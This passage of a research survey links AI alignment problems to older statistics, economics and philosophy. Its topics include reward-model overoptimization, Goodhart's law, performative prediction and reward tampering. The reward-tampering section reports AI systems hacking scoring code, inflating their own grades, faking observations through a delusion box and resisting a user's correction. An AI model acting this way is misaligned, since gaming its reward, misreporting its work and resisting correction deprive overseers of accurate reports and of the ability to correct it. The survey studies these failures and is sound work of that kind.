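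Other statisticians had worked on part of the problem much earlier. Waltz and Okhrin (2022) point out in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* that Blumenthal and Cohen were already studying how to estimate the largest of several averages in 1968. Blumenthal and Cohen, whom Smith and Winkler don't cite, proved that no method is free of bias for two normal distributions.

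### What the estimate is an estimate of

Decision analysts such as Smith and Winkler measure overestimation by subtracting the true value of the chosen option from the highest score. Machine-learning researchers such as van Hasselt instead subtract the true value of the best available option, which the system may not have chosen.

With ten projects, on average, the highest estimate is 2.18, the chosen project is worth 1.09, and the best project is worth 1.54. The disappointment is 1.09, but the highest estimate exceeds the best project's value by only 0.64. The mathematics still matches exactly. The chosen option can't be worth more than the best, so if the highest score overstates the best option's value, it must overstate the chosen option's value by at least as much.

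The distinction affects which remedies work. Van Hasselt's *double estimator* splits the data into two independent sets, using one to choose an option and the other to value it. Because the second set played no part in the choice, its estimate of the chosen option is right on average and the disappointment disappears. But the choice is sometimes wrong, so the estimate is too low as a measure of the best option's value. Q-learning needs to estimate the best option's value, so *Double Q-learning* sometimes undervalues actions. It still avoided the inflated values in roulette and found much better policies in a small maze.

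Van Hasselt wrote in 2010 that he was unaware of earlier work on the double estimator. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), he treated it as a form of *cross-validation*, the practice of testing a model on data not used to fit it, and traced that practice back to 1931. Waltz and Okhrin show that the double estimator is ordinary two-fold cross-validation if one swaps the roles of the two sets and averages the results. Machine-learning researchers had used cross-validation for years to compare models but hadn't applied it to this problem.

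Van Hasselt proved that the downward bias of cross-validation can be larger than the upward bias it is supposed to prevent. Cross-validation works best when all the options are equally good, which is also when the highest score is most misleading.

### Bidding lower and shrinking estimates

Atlantic's simpler remedy was to bid about 30% of what it thought a lease was worth, adjusting for competition and uncertainty. Capen estimated that this saved the company around $300 million at a single sale. Many managers disliked it, because lower bids won fewer leases and nobody would know for five or ten years whether a lease had been a mistake. Atlantic's research director saw an advantage in publishing the method, which he called "legalized collusion", because the whole industry would pay less if everyone bid lower.

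Thrun and Schwartz proposed much the same correction for Q-learning. A designer who can predict the size of the overestimate can subtract it as a *pseudo-cost*. This looks like a reinvention, though the idea is so simple that borrowing it would have helped little.

Unlike subtracting the same amount from every score, Smith and Winkler's Bayesian method can change which option wins, because it pulls noisier estimates further toward the average. Suppose project A has an estimate of 3 with error variance 1, and project B has an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25. If true values again have mean 0 and variance 1, A's adjusted estimate is 3/2, or 1.5, and B's is 2/1.25, or 1.6, so the company should choose B. The method's accuracy depends on its assumptions about how much true values and errors vary, which Q-learning systems often have to estimate as they learn.

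### When searching longer makes things worse

With normal errors, a longer search always finds a better option on average. That can change if a few of the errors are very large. Suppose that 1% of project estimates contain a serious spreadsheet mistake, so that their errors have a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1:

| Number of projects | Highest estimate, ordinary errors | True value, ordinary errors | True value, 1% serious mistakes |
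|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.03 |

A company choosing among ten projects will probably not encounter a mistake that matters. With a thousand, a project with a mistaken estimate almost always wins, and it is no better than one picked at random. The best number of projects to consider is about 40, when the winner is worth 1.26. A company that knew about the mistakes could do better by ignoring implausibly high estimates, but it would have to know which estimates are plausible.

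Developers of language models face a similar problem when they use a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They optimized a language model to score highly on the smaller ones. The large model's score for the answers rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

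When the language model simply generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the curve fit

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of drift from the base model, and α and β are constants. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. In the example with ordinary normal errors, the true value of the winner grows almost exactly in proportion to d, so β would be close to zero. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from something other than ordinary noise.

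Later work tested a remedy similar to one from Q-learning. Waltz and Okhrin describe *MaxMin Q-learning*, which keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest. In 2023, Coste and colleagues did the same with several reward models and greatly reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that year that combining reward models helps but doesn't eliminate the problem, because the models often make the same mistakes.

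Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a penalty on drift may not protect against very large, rare errors. If the errors have heavy enough tails, a model can get an enormous reward while drifting very little and giving answers no better than before. The open reward models they tested didn't seem to have such tails, so the proof shows only what could happen.

### Whether Goodhart's law is one thing

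Manheim and Garrabrant call selection for noise the *regressional* form of Goodhart's law and describe three other forms. In the *extremal* form, selection reaches conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it used to. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for. In the *causal* form, someone's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. If developers build enough windmills where a model predicts strong wind, they may slow the wind and make the model wrong. In the *adversarial* form, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends, as in the possibly invented story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

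These mechanisms need different remedies. An independent second estimate corrects for noise, but it won't stop the cobra breeders, because they can satisfy any number of independent inspectors. Similarly, shrinking an estimate toward the average won't fix a faulty wind gauge.

The regressional form doesn't fit well with the others. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. But with normal errors, each additional point of score predicts another half a point of value, however high the score is. The company is disappointed only if it doesn't halve the score when estimating value. Manheim and Garrabrant are right that no imperfect measure can avoid the gap between score and value, but a predictable gap is much less dangerous than a collapse of the relationship.

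In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, Braganza's group (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues for a single mechanism they call *proxy failure*: whenever people or natural processes reward or select on the basis of an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy worse. They allow that the failure is often only partial, and they develop the idea for neuroscience, economics and ecology.

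A single oil auction involves no such pressure. The geologists' estimates are as accurate after the sale as before, yet the winner still suffers the winner's curse. The argument is stronger where selection repeats and errors carry over. Q-learning builds each overestimate into later estimates, and training on a reward model makes answers that scored well by mistake more likely. In those settings, ordinary selection for error can gradually become the kind of pressure John and colleagues describe.

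Some published commentaries proposed extensions to the article. Ullman and Bridgers argued that it doesn't cover deliberate misunderstanding, as when a genie knows what a wish means but grants only its wording. This matters for AI because clearer instructions don't help if a system is only pretending to misunderstand. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues suggested that a diverse and changing set of agents makes proxy failure less severe.

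On this evidence, "Goodhart's law" names several related problems. "Proxy failure" covers those in which optimization damages the measure, but not the simplest one, in which the measure stays as good as before. Treating them all as one law is a jingle fallacy, and it could lead an engineer to fix noise when the problem is cheating. The optimizer's curse and maximization bias are a jangle, two names for the same problem. The winner's curse matches them only partially, because a bidder also has to allow for what rivals will do. Reward-model overoptimization is also only a partial match, because a reward model's errors are not just noise.

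## Predictions and rules that change behavior: the Lucas critique and performative prediction

A published forecast about people can change what they do, and so can a published rule. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank whose depositors hear that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. An archived Wikipedia article, *Self-fulfilling prophecy*, quotes a passage in which he contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers predict.

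Forecasts can also make themselves wrong. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so become wrong (recounted in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

The idea has had many names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists "Oedipus effect", "bootstrapped induction" and "Barnesian performativity" as later labels for Merton's concept. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck wrote about *reflexive predictions*. The word "performative" comes from J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances, such as "I promise", that perform an act instead of describing something. Ian Hacking described *looping effects*, in which people change their behavior because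 of a psychiatric diagnosis, and psychiatrists then have to revise the diagnosis.

Austin's version is only a loose match. Saying "I promise" makes a promise by convention, even if nobody believes the speaker, whereas a rumor about a bank affects the bank only if people act on it. Hacking's loop is closer to the problem machine-learning engineers face when a model changes the data they will use to retrain it.

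### Forecasts that survive publication

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked whether a forecaster could account for the public's reaction to a forecast and still be right. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters toward the leader or the underdog. If publishing a forecast f leads to the outcome R(f), the forecast comes true when R(f) = f, which means that f is a *fixed point* of R.

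They proved that a fixed point exists if the outcome has fixed limits and never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. For example, if a forecast that a candidate will get 0% of the vote leads to a higher share, and a forecast of 100% leads to a lower one, then the outcome goes from above the forecast to below it as the forecast rises. Since the outcome can't jump, it must equal the forecast somewhere in between.

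The proof gives no method for finding that forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how much people believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

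An obvious method is to publish a forecast, see what happens, and publish that outcome as the next forecast. Suppose a platform promotes videos that it expects to do well, so that a video's audience, in thousands, is 20 plus half the forecast. A forecast of 40 then confirms itself. Suppose also that drivers avoid a road when they expect a delay, so that the delay in minutes is 20 minus 1.5 times the forecast, or zero if that is negative. Here a forecast of 8 confirms itself. Both sets of forecasts below start at 10:

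| Round | Video forecast | Road forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 38.1 | 18.1 |
| 6 | 39.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 39.5 | 20 |
| 8 | 39.8 | 0 |

The video forecast halves its distance from 40 in every round, while the road forecast moves further from 8 until it alternates forever between no delay and 20 minutes. The 1954 theorem guarantees that both fixed points exist, but this kind of updating converges only to the one at 40.

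Economists had known the pattern since the 1930s from the *cobweb model*, in which farmers decide how much to plant based on the last price. Prices swing more and more widely if supply responds to price more strongly than demand does. A forecaster can avoid these widening swings by averaging the last forecast and the last outcome. In the road example, the forecasts would then go from 10 to 7.5, 8.1 and 8.0.

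### Lucas and the forecasters who kept refitting

In the 1970s, economists used large statistical models, fitted to past data, to simulate the effects of new policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected that the estimated parameters in these models reflect people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what they expect, so the old estimates no longer apply. He was mainly arguing against the belief that permanently higher inflation would bring a permanent boom.

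Household spending is one of Lucas's examples. In a simple version, people spend 90% of any income they expect to last and save temporary windfalls. If half the variation in income is temporary, a model fitted to the data will estimate that people spend 45 cents of each extra dollar. If the government then announces a permanent payment, the model will still predict 45 cents, but people who trust the announcement will spend 90.

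Lucas noticed that forecasters didn't treat their models as fixed. They often refitted their equations, rarely used data from before 1947, and adjusted their forecasts after a run of errors in the same direction. He thought this was sensible for short-term forecasting, and that the relationships in the data probably drifted in part because people adapted. But he argued that good short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a new policy. Machine-learning engineers now do something similar when they retrain a model because its data have shifted.

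### Gaming a classifier

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats a published rule as the first move in a game. In its example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school used the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

Suppose the school wants families that would own at least 100 books anyway, and no family will buy more than 60 to win a place. The school should then require 160. The right children get in, but a family with 100 books has to buy 60 it doesn't want. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal method for cases like this, where the cost of gaming is the difference between two prices. They also proved that the problem is computationally intractable for some other kinds of cost.

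Work of this kind usually assumes that applicants are rational and know the rule perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this assumption, borrowed from economics, gives fragile results. Such applicants would either move exactly to the cutoff or not move at all, so scores should bunch at the cutoff with a gap just below it. Credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern, although lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620. New York exam scores did bunch before 2012, but because teachers adjusted the marks. In the model, if even a small random share of applicants don't react, no rule remains the best for the data it produces. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest modeling people's responses as slightly noisy.

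Many economists responded to Lucas by building their models from individual decisions. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) argues that this was a mistake, both because Lucas's paper never mentions this approach and because estimates of individual behavior are open to the same critique.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, don't model why people react. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and assume only that a small change in the model has a limited effect on the data. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

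ε < γ/β.

- ε is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the model's loss, its error score, curves upward around the best parameters.
- β measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss.

This condition means that people's reactions must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared-error loss, γ and β are both 2 in the video and road examples, so ε must be below 1. It is 0.5 for the video and 1.5 for the road, so only the video example meets the condition.

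The 1954 theorem guaranteed only that a self-confirming forecast existed. The 2020 theorem guarantees that there is exactly one stable model, and gives a way to find it and a speed of convergence. It also covers models that make separate and imperfect predictions about many people. But it needs much stronger assumptions, which the road example doesn't meet even though it meets those of the 1954 theorem. A stable forecast can sometimes be found without them, as the averaged forecasts showed. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant of retraining that similarly combines the results of several earlier rounds.

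Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dropped the limit on people's reactions for forecasts that affect only the outcome. His method runs an algorithm that keeps correcting its forecasts, then picks one of the algorithm's past forecasting rules at random for each new case. Suppose an event happens only when the published forecast is below 50%, and always happens then. No single forecast can be right. But if a coin toss decides between forecasts of 49% and 51%, the event happens half the time and the forecasts are right on average. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability, provided only that their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

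### Accurate predictions, bad outcomes

A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose a bank sets interest rates by its forecasts, and each borrower then defaults with exactly the probability the bank predicted. A forecast of 50% for everyone would come true, but it wouldn't help the bank tell who will default. A forecast of 0% or 100% for everyone would never be wrong. Rewarding a system only for accuracy would not favor the 0% forecast over the 100% forecast, even though the 100% forecast leads every borrower to default.

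Perdomo proves that forecasts can match outcomes in this sense and still have the largest average error of any available model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, or predicting the world better as it is, from *steering*, or changing the world so that it is easier to predict. Steering is the part of this topic most directly relevant to the alignment problem, because accuracy is a proxy that a system can raise by changing people.

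To steer people's behavior well, a designer must know how they would react to models not yet in use. The designer generally can't learn this from data gathered under the current model. Lucas criticized policy simulations for the same reason.

Language models may be changing their own future training data through the people who use them. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found, in a study released in 2024 and extended in 2025, that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words ChatGPT favors, such as "delve", more often after its release. Recordings like these can end up as training data. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2023 that retraining a generative model partly on its own output converges if the share of generated data is small enough. Filtering out AI-written text would lower that share, but it wouldn't remove the speech of people who have picked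 up a model's vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues didn't measure the effect on later models, so the strength of the whole feedback loop is unknown.

### What each field took from the other

Perdomo and colleagues wrote in 2020 that performativity was well studied in policy-making but neglected in supervised learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner go further, calling the 2020 theorem an algorithmic analog of the 1954 one and writing that economists' theorizing "was lost on the development of statistics and machine learning". This is an unusually clear admission that a field missed an earlier result. Knowing the 1954 theorem alone would probably have changed little, since engineers were retraining their models anyway. Lucas's warning could have mattered more, because it concerns whether data gathered under one model can justify switching to another.

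Ideas have also moved from machine learning to economics. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a statistician who fits a model to honest past data and then applies it to people who can manipulate their answers. Goodhart's law is named after the paper's second author, Charles Goodhart.

Suppose a score adds 3 points for each unit of one feature and 1 point for each unit of another, and faking *a* units of either costs *a*²/2. Everyone then fakes 3 units of the first and 1 of the second, which raises each score by 10 at a cost of 5. Subtracting 10 from every score makes the predictions right again, but everyone still bears the cost of 5, because anyone who stopped faking would look worse than they are. Halving both weights would cut the distortion and the cost to a quarter. *Ridge regression*, which shrinks weights to avoid fitting noise, therefore also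 reduces gaming. Hennessy and Goodhart prove that a statistician who ignores the cost to other people will shrink the weights too little.

Hennessy and Goodhart's general remedy is to work out how people would respond to each candidate model, alter the training data to match, and choose the candidate that then fits best. This essentially minimizes what Perdomo and colleagues call *performative risk*, a model's expected loss on the data that results from its use, in a case where the costs of manipulation are known. Hennessy and Goodhart cite *Strategic Classification* but not Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper. This omission is weak evidence of duplication, particularly since Jagadeesan and colleagues had already cited an earlier version of Hennessy and Goodhart's work.

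For a single forecast of a single number, the 1954 problem exactly matches performative stability under squared error, because both require R(f) = f. The convergence condition is then the same as the cobweb model's, so that part of the 2020 theorem duplicates a much older result. The match is partial for models that make imperfect predictions about many people, because a model can be stable without its individual predictions coming true. The Lucas critique describes the same mechanism but is also a partial match, because Lucas wanted to predict the effects of untried policies, while stability concerns only the model already in use.

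In Merton's bank example, the forecast that nobody will panic and the forecast that everybody will are both self-confirming, and a rumor can move the bank from the first outcome to the second. The 2020 condition guarantees a single stable point, so it rules out bank runs by assumption.

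## Tampering with the reward itself: wireheading, the experience machine and falsified accounts

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats kept pressing a lever to stimulate their own brains electrically. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the rats neglected food and sleep, and that people with electrodes in their brains have shown similar effects. The name *wireheading* comes from such experiments.

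Everitt and colleagues use *reward tampering* only for cheating in which an AI system interferes with the process that produces its reward. A teacher who changes pupils' answers after they hand in a test is doing the equivalent. Drilling pupils only on the tested topics also games the test, but it isn't tampering, because the scores still record how well the pupils answered.

A system could tamper with the reward function or with the information that reaches it. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code, so a capable system might use it to set its own score. A self-driving car might instead find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

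Africa and Ting (2025) point out in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that the difference between gaming a reward and tampering with it affects the remedy. Designers can respond to gaming by writing a better reward, but that won't help if the system controls the signal.

### Valuing experiences or valuing the world

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine floating in a tank while scientists stimulate their brains to give them any experiences they choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They wouldn't know they were in the tank. Other people could plug in too, so readers wouldn't need to stay out to look after them. If nothing matters except how life feels, readers should plug in permanently.

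Nozick thought we wouldn't plug into the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people didn't make. He also imagined a *result machine*, which would bring about in the world whatever its user would have achieved. He found even that disturbing, because it would live our lives for us.

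In 1989 Nozick returned to the question with the example of a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work and whose wife and children secretly betray or detest him. The man never finds out, and he is happy. Few parents would wish such a life for a child. "We care about what is actually the case," Nozick wrote.

Hedonists about well-being think that a life goes well or badly for someone only because of its pleasures and pains, so for them only experience matters. Nozick thought that the state of the world matters too. His experience machine improves what someone experiences without making any of it true. A reward function can likewise depend on the state of the world or only on what a system observes.

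### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a *delusion box* that an AI agent can program to alter all its observations however it likes. They asked what four idealized agents with unlimited computing power would do with it.

An agent that maximizes reward uses the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. It does this once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds. An agent with a goal also uses the box, because Ring and Orseau define the goal by what the agent observes, and faking the right observations is usually quicker than bringing them about in the world. An agent designed to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable.

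Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself. Nozick similarly argued that we want contact with a reality we didn't make. But an agent that only wants to learn wouldn't do useful work for people either.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximizing agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive true information. When they let the environment rewrite the agent's code, the agent in a simple case behaves exactly like one that wants only to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and can only lose it. Such an agent would have a reason to defend its box, whereas Nozick's person in the tank threatens nobody.

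### Judging the future by present goals

One way to remove the incentive to tamper is to change how the agent evaluates its plans. Suppose Θₜ is the reward function's settings at time t. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximizes the total of R(sₜ; Θₜ), so it can gain by changing the later settings. An agent that instead maximizes the total of R(sₜ; Θₖ) judges every future state by its current settings, so it gains nothing from higher rewards under changed settings.

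According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this, in 2007, and Daniel Dewey was among those who discussed it in 2011. A person who turns down the experience machine reasons in much the same way, judging life in the tank by their current values rather than by how satisfied they would be once inside.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward tampering with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change the function's settings itself.

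| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will observe | Makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both |
| By its present settings, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behavior | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present settings, ignoring that effect | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that collects rocks has no incentive to wirehead, but it resists correction, which is arguably worse. The agent that collects diamonds does what the designer wants only under certain assumptions. One is that nobody else responds to its reward function. If other people would trust the agent more with a different reward function, it has a reason to change the one it has.

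None of these agents is safe from the delusion box, since an unchanged reward function can still receive false information. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera knows that it hasn't collected one. Hibbard's proposal works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has an accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents without an accurate model have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

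### What people say about the machine

For decades, most philosophers who discussed the machine thought it refuted hedonism. Later experiments made this less certain. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found that most students gave Nozick's answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes how answers changed when researchers altered the story. Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in one. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill.

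| Version | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| A short version of the machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 71% |
| A pill (Hindriks and Douven) | 47% |
| A stranger already half in the machine (Weijers) | 45% |
| Leaving a machine one is already in (De Brigard) | 13% |

People seem to favor what they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. De Brigard's most striking figure, 13%, is also the weakest, because it represents 3 people out of 24 and he never gave anyone Nozick's original version for comparison. In Weijers's study, about a third of those who refused the machine rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

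Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) defended the older view. Asked about two equally pleasant lives, over 90% of respondents said that a stranger should choose the one in touch with reality. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that respondents could not answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say.

These experiments weaken the case against hedonism, but they matter little for AI design, because a designer who wants diamonds wants real ones regardless of what makes a human life go well.

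The pill is more relevant. It changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so it resembles tampering with the reward function, while the experience machine resembles tampering with its inputs. The rats' electrode was also more like a pill, because it didn't deceive them about where they were.

The parallel with Nozick also fails in other ways. He argued that contact with reality is valuable whether or not anyone wants it, whereas theories of reward tampering concern only what an agent would do. Designers would happily accept Nozick's result machine, since they want the result and don't need the system to live a life of its own. Reward also need not be anything like pleasure, or even something the trained system pursues.

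### When some falsification is worth accepting

An economist is more likely to ask how much tampering is too much. In Marginal Revolution's *Nozick's experience machine* (2006), an economics blogger asks at what age or income someone should plug in. The blogger thinks the choice would be easy for someone on their deathbed if the machine offered eighty more years of experienced time.

Economists treat lying in the same way in their theory of falsified reports. In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) studied someone who shares the risk of an uncertain income with a partner and can misstate that income at a cost. The best contract that leaves no reason to lie sets the same payment to the partner for all low incomes. Above them, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income. Because a contract that rules out every lie may share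 too little of the risk, the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though never at the highest incomes.

A simpler model shows why an employer might put up with false reports. Suppose an employer pays a worker b for each unit of reported output. The worker produces e real units at a personal cost of e²/2, and invents f more at a cost of kf²/2, so a higher k makes faking harder. The worker keeps going until one more unit costs as much as it pays, which gives e = b and f = b/k. Only real output is worth anything, at 1 per unit, and the pay just moves money from one side to the other. The total gain is therefore

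b − b²/2 − b²/(2k),

which is largest when b = k/(1 + k).

| Difficulty of faking, k | Best pay rate | Real output | Invented output | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faking impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

At the best pay rate, half of the report is false when k is 1, and about nine-tenths is false when k is 0.1. Reported output is 1 in every row, so the employer can't learn from the reports alone how much of the work is real. Paying less reduces the amount of faking but not the share of the report that is false, which is 1/(1 + k) at any pay rate. The employer could get an honest report only by paying nothing, and then nobody would do any work.

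This conclusion assumes that the first bit of faking costs the worker almost nothing. Suppose every invented unit also carries a fixed penalty of 0.5. When k is 1, the best pay rate is still 0.5, but the worker invents nothing and the gain rises from 0.25 to 0.375. A penalty of 1 would allow the full pay rate with no faking. Penalizing the first invented unit is therefore more useful than penalizing large fabrications very heavily.

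Company accounts raise the same problem. *A Generalized Principal Agent Model With Lying Costs* recounts how companies came to pay managers in shares and options, on the argument that owners couldn't easily observe managers' work. Such pay also gives managers a reason to make profits look better than they are. In 1985 the accounting researcher Paul Healy found that managers adjusted reported income to suit their bonus plans. When a plan capped the bonus, for example, they tended to postpone reporting profits that would have earned them nothing extra that year.

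Employees can also try to influence the people who judge them, for example by lobbying a manager for a promotion. In 1988 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called these efforts *influence activities*. A firm can discourage lobbying by making its decisions less responsive to what employees say, but it then loses some useful information.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, in which the system's reward depends on what the user would have taught it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The system then gains nothing by manipulating the user, but it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made if the system had followed that policy.

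### Tolerating tampering or removing the reason for it

Lacker and Weinberg accept some falsification, but Everitt and colleagues look for designs that give a system no reason to tamper. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward will work indefinitely, because a capable enough system may get around most defenses. In the worker model, this corresponds to k falling as systems improve. When k is close to zero, almost the whole report is false and the worker does almost no real work.

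The economists' tolerance of some tampering also depends on the contract staying in force. A manager who falsifies the accounts still faces the same owners and courts, but a system that replaces its reward function escapes any penalty the old one contained. Accepting a little tampering may be sensible when it affects only some of the inputs and each act carries a penalty, but it would be reckless when a system can rewrite the reward function.

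Wang and Huang conjecture that a system puts all its effort into the task until its capability passes a threshold, and then starts to degrade the evaluation. Making the system more capable could then leave its designer worse off. They offer only a partial argument for the conjecture. In the worker model, whether there is a threshold depends on the cost of the first false unit. With no fixed penalty, the worker fakes something at every positive pay rate. Wang and Huang cite neither Lacker and Weinberg nor Everitt and colleagues, though the work of both bears directly on the question.

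### Evidence from trained systems

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models to do arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarize news stories. In one condition, each model graded its own answers and the grade became its reward. In another, each model still graded itself, but an outside measure set the reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, the self-grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't.

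More than half of the exaggeration therefore appeared without any incentive. Both figures are probably too high, because the outside measure compares a summary's wording with a reference version, and a good summary can score well below 1. The incentive still had a clear effect. When one model's own grades set its reward, it earned about 0.95 for summaries whose measured quality was about 0.05. With an outside reward, measured quality was about 0.20. The other model got about three-quarters of its arithmetic right but still overrated itself.

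This is a weak test of whether models look for ways to tamper, because the researchers gave them direct control of the reward. METR found o3 hacking the scoring code, which is more worrying in that respect. Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested the effect of penalizing tampering, using small agents in a grid instead of language models. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also earned reward for relieving simulated needs, up to a total of 0.75 per attempt. Some agents had an extra action that reset the needs directly. Agents with that action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it.

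The best strategy was to tamper once or twice and then reach the goal, which gave a total reward of at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. The agents got about 0.7 and acted almost at random, so Metoyer describes them as failing to learn the task, which is more accurate than saying they learned to tamper.

In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action restored performance on the task in all 20 runs, although Metoyer had predicted that it wouldn't. In seven of those runs, agents still tampered at least once per attempt on average. A penalty of 0.01 restored performance in only three runs. As in the worker model, a high enough penalty made tampering mostly harmless without eliminating it. But theories of reward tampering usually describe ideal agents, and an ideal agent would have solved this task even with no penalty for tampering. Removing the incentive in theory may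 therefore not be enough if ordinary training still goes wrong.

### How closely the versions match

Nozick's experience machine partly matches the delusion box. Both depend on the difference between valuing what one observes and valuing what is true, but results about what people would choose can't be used to predict what a trained system will do. Costly falsification matches tampering with inputs more closely, since in both cases an agent gives something up to distort a report. It matches tampering with the reward function only loosely, because economists don't usually let the agent rewrite the contract.

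Ring and Orseau probably didn't take their idea from Nozick, as the works they cite are mainly about AI and computability. If they duplicated anything, it was more likely an argument from their own field. The online forum LessWrong credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar, earlier argument about AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner.

The economics of falsification is the stronger candidate for a missed result. Africa and Ting cite no economists, and their proof that tampering always wins assumes that it is always available, costs nothing and earns the maximum reward. Decades earlier, Lacker and Weinberg had shown how much depends on the cost of a false report. If an engineer can't make tampering impossible, the most useful question may be how costly the first attempt is.

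## Inferring goals from choices: inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice

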